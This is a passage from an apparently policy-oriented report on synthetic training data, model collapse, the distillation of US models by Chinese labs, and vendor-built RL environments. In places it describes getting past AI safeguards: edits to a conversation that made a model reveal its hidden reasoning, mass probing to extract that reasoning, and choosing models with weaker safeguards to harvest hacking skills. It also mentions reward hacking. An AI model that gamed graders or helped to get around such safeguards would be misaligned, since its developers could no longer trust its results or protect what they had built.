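R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to copy, but people had written the competition problems and exam questions it practised on, as well as most of the text V3 was trained on. R1-Zero's output also mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples that human annotators had helped to rewrite and check. These requirements are still modest, since DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems in its reinforcement learning data, and a large lab could collect that many without a data vendor.

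### Generating tasks for agents

Tool use is harder to teach this way, because a program can't check a customer-service conversation as easily as the answer to a math problem. Moonshot therefore simulated nearly everything. It collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real software tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, in fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents with different tools and wrote tasks for them, with a scoring guide for each task.

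Moonshot used one model to imitate the user and a simulator to stand in for the tools. The simulator tracked what each action changed and sometimes made actions fail. A judge model discarded every attempt that didn't meet the scoring guide, leaving tens of thousands of training examples. Moonshot accepts that simulators are not fully realistic, so for programming it ran real code in isolated test systems.

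K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Moonshot says this beats most rival models that answer without extended reasoning. The score reflects all of K2's training, so it can't show how much the generated tasks contributed. Still, a Chinese lab was producing agent data at scale by mid-2025, which counts against Dagher's premise that progress depends on data that people make to order. But Chinese labs' reported spending with American vendors suggests that generated data doesn't replace everything they buy.

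### How much human text synthetic text can replace

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the most systematic study of synthetic data in pretraining, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, rewritten web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model were at least as useful as those by a 70-billion-parameter one, so a lab doesn't need a frontier model for this work.

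K2-Horizon's developers used a higher share of synthetic data, about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens (roughly 45%) behind four of their models. The largest model, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, ranked first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks against four open models of the same period, but trailed on expert-level science. The higher share is consistent with Kang and colleagues' findings, because they measured prediction error on English text without code or maths, while much of K2-Horizon's synthetic text consisted of worked solutions in those subjects.

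The developers also found evidence that the best mixture depends on scale. In training runs with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in instruction-style data averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, while a web-heavy mixture averaged 36.6. For a model with 31 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 55.1 and 57.4 respectively, so they chose the web-heavy mixture. That forecast extrapolates 20-fold in model size and about 340-fold in tokens, so a gap of about two points is weak evidence. The forecast does agree with Kang and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerated less synthetic text.

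A French company, Pleias, removed web text altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used them to train a model with 600 million parameters. Pleias then trained identical models on English Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. The synthetic version beat both by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 points on open-ended ones, even after the other two were fine-tuned. It did badly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The model is also tiny, and the models that generated its data were trained on examples from a frontier model.

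In post-training, synthetic data is far cheaper than human data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared the two kinds of preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers is better. A synthetic example cost one to two cents, and they estimated that a human one would cost about $1.30. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters made most of their gains from synthetic data within a few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. Human data kept improving them, and at $13,000 two of the three had passed their synthetic peak on a helpfulness test, but none had on summarisation. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic examples, which all came from one small model, limited the gains. The study covered only general helpfulness and summaries of Reddit posts, so it can't show whether a model could replace the consultants and engineers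 whom vendors hire.

### Does training on model output ruin later models?

The usual objection to relying on synthetic data is model collapse, which researchers generally trace to a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and co-authors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes model collapse as performance worsening with each training cycle until the model is useless.

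Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and one document in 1,000 mentions a particular fact. If the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn the fact. Rare material disappears first, and the text drifts towards whatever is common. Real models lose more, because finite sampling is only one of three accumulating errors that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists. The other two are that a model can't represent everything in its data and that training doesn't find the best possible model.

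*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) works out how fast the damage grows in a simplified case where the data follow a bell curve. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the expected distance from the original data is at least

1 − exp(−T² × d / (128π × n))

where T is the number of generations, d reflects how complex the data are, and n is the smallest sample any generation uses. While the distance is small, it grows with the square of T, so the minimum damage after five generations is about 25 times that after one.

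Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in 2024 that labs don't discard their human text. They found that errors stay bounded when labs keep that text and add synthetic text to it. *The Deterministic Horizon* also reports that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Elvis Dohmatob and co-authors in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied the kind of model behind many image generators and found that the data still drifted from round to round when 10% of each round's data was fresh.

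Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of human data. A lab that is short of human text doesn't have that much, so it must choose between synthetic text and repeating what it has. In Moonshot's test, rewriting the text worked better than repeating it.

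Chinese labs are far from the dangerous case, because they have trillions of tokens of human text and can keep them. Checkers also protect them, because when a program runs a piece of code and rejects it, the rejection adds information that the generator didn't have. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes earlier work in which models kept improving with more synthetic data as long as they had this kind of feedback. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic training, and nobody has published a test of several generations at frontier scale.

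### What synthetic data costs in chips

A lab can make up for missing data by using compute to generate and check synthetic data. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), stretching a limited stock of human text with generated text took 27% of all the compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

The chip-hours needed are

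H = K / (s × v)

where K is the number of tokens the lab wants to keep, s is the share that survives checking, and v is the number of tokens one chip writes in an hour. Suppose a lab wants a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and each H100 writes 3 million tokens an hour. Checking answers with a program takes little compute by comparison, so the example ignores it. The table compares the result with the roughly 6.7 million H100-hours that pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take at 40% of the chip's rated speed.

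| Share kept | Tokens generated | H100-hours | Compared with pretraining V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checking) | 1 trillion | 0.33 million | 5% |
| 25% | 4 trillion | 1.3 million | 20% |
| 1% | 100 trillion | 33 million | 5 times as much |

The middle row seems realistic based on DeepSeek's own figures. DeepSeek used about 5,000 H800 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data for R1, producing 805,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens. That is about 860,000 usable tokens per chip-hour, compared with 750,000 in the middle row.

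On these assumptions, about 620 H100s could produce the trillion tokens in 90 days, a small share of a large Chinese lab's computing power. If only 1% of the tokens are kept, the lab needs about 15,400 H100s over the same period. That is nearly a third of a cluster the size of the one Meituan reports, and Meituan's domestic chips are probably slower than H100s. Difficult agent tasks are probably closer to this case, because each attempt can use more than 100,000 tokens and most attempts may fail.

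K2-Horizon's developers didn't check the maths solutions or run the generated code, because they reasoned that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. But poorly chosen problems can waste compute. The developers threw away solutions by Alibaba's Qwen3 that ran over the length limit, and 59% of those were for questions about prime numbers, which made up only 4% of the maths problems.

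Dagher is therefore right that a ban on data sales would make Chinese labs use more compute, but two things lessen the burden. Generating text is inference, and Wu and colleagues judged that Chinese labs already run much of their inference on domestic chips. A data shortage would therefore use up the chips that Washington has least power to withhold. Chinese labs can also download synthetic data that others have already generated, including the data that K2-Horizon's developers and Pleias have put online. The extra compute matters mainly for data that nobody has published, such as simulations of a particular kind of professional work.

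### Where the method fails

Generated data is weakest on tasks without a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but no program can certify a legal strategy or a market analysis. A common substitute is to have a second model judge the answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes other substitutes, such as taking a majority vote among a model's own answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trains on tasks with and without checkers, and uses strict right-or-wrong scoring only where a checker exists.

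A model in training can learn to get high scores from a judge without doing the task well. When DeepSeek used a learned judge of helpfulness, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used that judge only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Human experts can still provide what these methods lack, a trustworthy verdict on work that a program can't grade.

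Synthetic data also can't supply facts missing from both the generator and its source text. A model can rewrite an article about a 2027 chip design in ten styles, but only if someone gives it the article. Pleias's weak results on broad knowledge come from the same limit, since 58,698 articles leave out most of what is on the web. A checker helps only when a computer can test the claim, such as whether a program works. Learning how a new virus behaves takes a laboratory.

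Finally, models inherit the generator's habits and mistakes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS ended 73% of K2-Horizon's programming tasks with "Good luck!", which the developers had to strip out. Plausible false statements are harder to find, and Moonshot lists factual errors and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems of using synthetic data at larger scale. Pleias found that a model learns always to answer if every generated question has a confident answer, so the company made 20% of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, which gives labs a reason to use the best model they can get access to, including a foreign competitor's.

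## How much do rivals gain from the outputs of foreign models?

Most of the strongest models a Chinese lab could use to generate data are American, and their owners' terms of service generally forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. Chinese labs have done so anyway. In 2026, American companies and agencies published detailed accusations about the scale of this practice, but much less about how much it helps the labs.

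### What labs collect

A company that distils its own model can learn more from it than an outsider can. Suppose the larger model, the teacher, is choosing its next word and gives one candidate a probability of 70%, another 20% and a third 10%. The owner can see these numbers and train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them by minimising

L = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for each candidate v and q(v) is the student's. An outsider sees only the word the teacher picked, and can only train the student to make that word more likely. The owner also has the teacher's full reasoning, which American companies now mostly hide from customers or replace with a summary.

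*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, the channel by which programs send requests to a model, because the API doesn't expose the right information. Its author, Nathan Lambert, the Allen Institute researcher who found almost no data industry in China, therefore prefers to call the outsider's version synthetic data. The outsider can still collect several useful things.

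| What the lab collects | Reported example | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and written-out reasoning | Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer | Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning |
| Records of coding and tool use | Xiaomi ran its own users' saved sessions through Claude | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Grades | DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a marking guide | Reinforcement learning, or filtering of other data |
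| New tasks and tests | Z.ai had Claude write tasks and solutions | Several stages |

Rivals probably gain most from using foreign models' outputs in fine-tuning and midtraining. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that outputs from a stronger model are a key ingredient in both stages, where they start the student model off with good reasoning habits. Using the very best models as graders throughout reinforcement learning would cost too much for too small a gain.

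### The accusations

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

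In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about a larger campaign by Alibaba, and on 10 September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
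| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The periods in the table differ too much for it to serve as a ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate in July, for instance, was about 860,000 exchanges, more than three times Moonshot's average. The June letter's figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, overlaps with the September figure.

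Some of the material came from ordinary users. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers its replies, and saved exchanges to train on. SenseTime bought transcripts from middlemen who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

Only Anthropic can see the records behind these counts. It competes with the labs it accuses and has long supported chip controls, and in February it argued that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Those are reasons for caution about its conclusions, but the details are specific enough that inventing them would be a strange risk for a company. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, describes the counts as the provider's allegations.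 Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is less than a third of the September figure for Alibaba alone because it covers only the February and June disclosures.

The US government made stronger claims than Anthropic about the significance of the harvesting. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the strategy of six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun), and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

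The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't estimate how much worse any Chinese model would have been without American outputs, and parts of their account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and the two American models came out in the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. They also list GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free, among the models Moonshot distilled.

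The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks K3 came too soon after Fable 5 for the data to have had much effect. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's campaign as overwhelmingly aimed at Anthropic's older Opus models, and the only attempts on Fable it mentions are by Z.ai. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had supported the agencies' account in July, so the government may have evidence it hasn't published.

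China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, *Global Times*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets an earlier White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep competition in AI aligned with American interests.

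The ministry is right that distillation is common. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open models and that the Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly." But the fact that distillation is common doesn't answer the accusation about stolen payment cards and false identities, or the accusation that Chinese labs passed Chinese users' data to an American company. The latter may embarrass the labs most at home, and Caixin, a Chinese business outlet, put it in the headline of *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

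### How much text this is

The February total of 16 million exchanges is tiny next to a pretraining corpus. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, it would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a corpus of 15 trillion. The 2,000-token assumption may be low, since Lambert guesses 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for the long coding and tool-use sessions that Moonshot and MiniMax collected. The comparison is different for fine-tuning sets, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, teaching material on post-training, gives the sizes of some well-known ones.

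| Text | Tokens | Share of a 15-trillion corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, an open fine-tuning set from 2024 | About 0.5 billion | 0.003% |
| OpenThoughts 3, an open set of reasoning examples | About 10 billion | 0.07% |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | 0.1% |
| February total at 2,000 tokens each | 32 billion | 0.2% |
| Moonshot and MiniMax in February, Lambert's estimate | 150–400 billion | 1–3% |
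| Alibaba, May to July, at 2,000 tokens each | 302 billion | 2% |

Labs don't train on everything they collect. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and other labs used some for grading or for building software. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and a lab would have that many if it kept one in eight of the tokens in the February total.

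The material is also cheap. At an illustrative $20 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $640,000, roughly twice the $300,000 price Epoch AI gave for a Slack-style environment. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Chinese users often pay 70–90% less than the official price on the grey market. That discount would bring the bill below $200,000.

A lab could also afford to generate that many tokens with its own model. At the 3 million tokens an hour assumed earlier for one H100, 32 billion tokens would take five chips 90 days, or fifty chips if the model were large enough to run ten times more slowly. A Chinese lab therefore harvests Claude's outputs mainly because Claude can do things the lab's own model cannot, rather than to save chips. If Claude solves half of a set of difficult tasks and the lab's own model solves one in fifty, the lab needs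 25 times as many attempts with its model to get the same number of good solutions.

### What the outputs are worth

Foreign models' outputs help rivals most clearly just before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model nothing from a problem it always fails. A model that solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If training on examples from a stronger model raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%, and reinforcement learning can improve the model from there.

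*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments comparing distillation with reinforcement learning on two measures: how often a model is right on a single attempt, and how often at least one of many attempts is right. Reinforcement learning improved the first more, but distillation improved the second more. An ambitious lab would therefore distil first, then use reinforcement learning to make the model reliably find answers that it finds only occasionally after distillation.

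Both sides of the dispute accept something like this, but they disagree about how much the head start is worth. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a sceptical essay by a researcher at the US company Zyphra, argues that harvested data gets training started, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where other models' outputs are actively unhelpful. A lab without a teacher can train on the best of its own model's answers, using some extra compute, or do without examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Every lab has to solve the harder problems itself, such as building varied environments and graders that a model can't cheat.

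The essay also compares distillation with buying data. American labs train on work by data vendors' experts, while Chinese labs train on the outputs of models that learned from those experts, which is cheaper and easier. If this is right, American models' outputs and American vendors' data are partly the same product at different prices. The author thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the work if Chinese labs lost access to both.

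Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less useful as labs put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics tested by CritPt. In such a field, examples from the leading model could quickly produce a large gain.

Later evidence weakens part of Lambert's case. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its V4 model and were probably the work of a small team. By July, Anthropic was counting 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. That total includes requests DeepSeek relayed for paying customers, only some of which may have gone into training, but it is too large to dismiss as a small team's experiment. DeepSeek had released V4 by then, so the larger volume could only matter for later models.

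Anthropic has the best data on this question but has published little of it. In its September report, it says that distillation in its own research produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It also found that a model distilled on other subjects can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, because better reasoning helps across subjects. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the gains, the size of the student model or what it was compared with. These details matter because a large improvement to a weak model would be little evidence of how much distillation could help Kimi K3.

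Epoch AI published the most careful public estimate of these gains in April. It starts with the models DeepSeek made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Maths problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
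| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model with a fifth of R1's active parameters scored within five points of R1 on ordinary maths problems but 22 points below it on science questions, which draw on more knowledge. The pretraining compute needed to reach the same score fell several-fold for science and a hundredfold or more for maths.

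A lab that wants a good general model can't expect the saving found for maths. Epoch AI found a little evidence beyond maths. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from and do only slightly worse on many tests, though much worse on some. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

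If a Chinese lab had a tenth of an American lab's compute and distillation made its training three times as efficient, it would compete as if it had nearly a third. But the saving applies only to training the finished model. The lab would still need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

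In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and co-authors fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but they improved little on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. Later work trained models on a stronger model's reasoning as well as its answers, and used far more data. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) notes that the Qwen models distilled from R1 trained on up to 800,000 of its responses, enough that they probably learned new mathematics as well as a way of reasoning.

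Distillation on its own tends to leave the student model weaker than its teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested a variant in which the student writes the answers and the teacher corrects them token by token. Every student became more accurate on a single attempt, but none did better in one attempt than it had in many attempts before training. The gains came from problems the student could already solve some of the time. Smaller students stayed further below the teacher.

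This seems to contradict the finding that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, but the methods differ. A student that trains on the teacher's own solutions sees approaches it would never have produced, while a student that only gets corrections to its own attempts mostly does not. These corrections also require the teacher's probabilities, so Chinese labs can't get them from Claude through an API. The models tested were also small, including ones with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Moonshot's K2 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, and K3 has more in total than K2, so the limits on small students may not apply to them.

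A lab that continues with reinforcement learning can surpass its teacher, because a program that checks answers will reward a better solution than the teacher's. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time stronger than the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A foreign lab would find this harder without the teacher's weights, but it can learn from several teachers at once. The three agencies list variants of Claude, GPT and Gemini among the models whose outputs Moonshot harvested.

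A lab can't collect a teacher model's outputs until that model is on sale, and it then has to filter them, train and test before it releases its own model. The first step can be short, as MiniMax showed by switching to a new model within a day. But if the whole process takes three or four months and American companies release a better model in the meantime, a lab that relies on distillation will usually have learned from a model that is no longer the best. This could explain why Chinese models lag, but so could a shortage of chips. Epoch AI concludes that distillation is mainly a way to catch up, although a lab that has caught up is better placed to overtake with an invention of its own.

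The strongest model may not be the best teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students and found that models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Lambert reports the same problem with Olmo. By contrast, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the better performer when two teachers differ substantially, partly because it solves more problems and so supplies more usable examples. The students in both studies included small models, and neither study can show how much a lab with a trillion-parameter model would gain from using Claude instead of the best Chinese model. If the gain is small, Washington has little to withhold, because China's best open models are free to all Chinese labs.

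Public evidence doesn't yet show how much of Chinese progress came from distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, and some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. These traces show that American outputs entered the training data, but not how much they improved the models, and SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability. Training the same model with and without the American outputs would measure their effect directly. Alibaba or Moonshot could do this at some expense, but neither has any reason to publish the result.

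### What Washington and the companies have done

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It has added software that looks for distillation in its traffic and identity checks for suspicious accounts, and it now shows summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new customers from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal that reasoning. Labs have got around earlier measures. One lab sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways to extract the reasoning, found a few that worked, and used them in a larger campaign.

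Hiding the reasoning is nevertheless the best defence that researchers have found. *DistillGuard* (2026) tried nine defence settings on a 14-billion-parameter teacher model and used three tests to measure how much a 7-billion-parameter student learned from its outputs. Removing the reasoning cut the benefit on a maths test to 46% of the undefended level. In the other 26 combinations of setting and test, the benefit stayed between 93% and 103%. Rewording or perturbing the outputs did not consistently reduce the benefit at any strength.

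This casts doubt on the three agencies' recommendation that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. *DistillGuard* used two related models and an attacker who did not try to adapt, but a real lab would try harder. It would also go on to reinforcement learning, which *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* finds is enough to undo the defences. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also unknowingly pay for worse answers.

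Government action has been slower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes a White House memorandum of 23 April that found deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. The memorandum proposed to share information, develop good practice and "explore" ways to hold offenders accountable, which did not impress Uren. By May, a congressional committee had advanced a bill on distillation. In June, the administration planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, after K3.

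Blocking the supply of model outputs is hard because the labs are a small part of the demand. Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models to Chinese students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to labs. Closing a lab's accounts doesn't stop this trade, which would exist even if no lab distilled models.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk argues that Washington should punish fraud rather than ban distillation. He considers a ban unenforceable, since anyone who can read a model's output can turn it into training data, and says the government already has the legal powers to sanction labs that use false identities at industrial scale. He expects successful enforcement to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, and credits R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own reinforcement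 learning.

The distinction also protects American developers, who would suffer much of the harm from a broader rule. Lambert fears that Congress might make it legally risky to use Chinese open models because their makers distilled American ones. University researchers and small companies rely on those models, and he thinks replacing them would take at least six months. Chinese labs would probably keep distilling American models anyway, just as he says Chinese makers of video models have disregarded copyright.

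*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) presents an economic model of an established company and an imitator. Penalties can deter the imitator if the chance of detection rises with the amount it distils. When the company can't reliably detect distillation, it can instead distil its own model and sell the result, if it can do so cheaply enough. Chinese labs fit this economic model imperfectly. Anthropic detected their distillation, but usually after millions of exchanges, and a cheaper Claude would do little to discourage a lab that gives its weights away and can't legally buy Claude.

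If Chinese labs could no longer train on the outputs of foreign models, Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects only a temporary setback. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he predicts that independent labs would suffer most, because companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data of their own. Anthropic's counts cast some doubt on this, since by far the largest distillation campaign it has reported was by Alibaba, which is also a large company. Xu has also suggested to Lambert that American labs might benefit from letting some distillation continue, because labs that depend on it may never learn to lead. Critics of chip controls make the same argument, and it has the same weakness in both cases, which is that Chinese labs can distil and do their own research at the same time, as DeepSeek has.

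Washington worries about security as well as commerce. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers and reports that China's armed forces and police use models built partly by distilling Western ones. These models may lack the originals' safety limits. Safeguards on a single model have had some effect in keeping rivals from copying the most dangerous skills. Z.ai tried to harvest Fable's hacking ability, found that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

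If only one company defends against distillation, rivals will mostly harvest outputs from other companies' models instead, so denying them would require every American company with a comparable model to match the strictest. Withholding a model from sale is a surer method. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. In June the government in effect did the same with Fable through export controls, which it lifted by the end of the month. Uren thinks the controls would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they also kept almost everyone else from using the model.

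## Can rivals replace the specialist data they buy from US companies?

Chinese labs also openly buy specialist data from some of the American vendors that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. If the US government stopped these sales, the damage to the Chinese labs would last until they could make the same data or find another seller.

### What a vendor delivers

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI labs for Epoch AI, give the example of an RL environment that copies the rental site Airbnb. Programmers build a website with realistic listings, prices and filters. A task might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on given dates. The model reads the page, clicks, types and submits an answer, and a grader scores it against the correct one. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one, which is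 to fix a bug in a software project, with a set of tests that pass only when the bug is gone.

Grading is harder when there is no single right answer. For a legal memo, a lawyer writes a marking guide and a second model applies it. In *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview on the Chinese site TMTPost (钛媒体), He Yunzhong of Scale AI compares this second model to a teaching assistant marking history exams. The assistant doesn't need to be brilliant, because the professor's guide already describes what a good answer contains. Some tasks need more than a hundred marking criteria, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese technology outlet Guixingren (硅星人).

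| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of Slack, the workplace chat program | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |
| Compute to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |

Vendors publish no price lists, so most of these prices are what Barber and Denain's interviewees remembered, though several people independently gave the same range for tasks. The compute figure is an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments and so benefits if labs believe that cheap tasks waste compute.

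### Why quality is hard

In *揭秘Mercor*, Zhou (2026) describes the work behind one fault-finding task that Mercor made with the coding company Cognition. An engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring tools and an isolated test system, and supplies a reference repair. On some Mercor projects, a reviewer then approves each task, sends it back or discards it.

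A task can still go wrong in several ways. The model may find a way to score points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In some coding environments, a model can look through the project's later history and copy the fix. A task can also be too hard or too easy to teach anything. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. Contractors may have a chatbot do the work they are paid for. Guixingren notes that OpenAI checked 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them.

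Faulty tasks are expensive because the lab trains on them before it discovers the fault. The cost of each sound task is roughly

cost = (p + c) / (1 − d)

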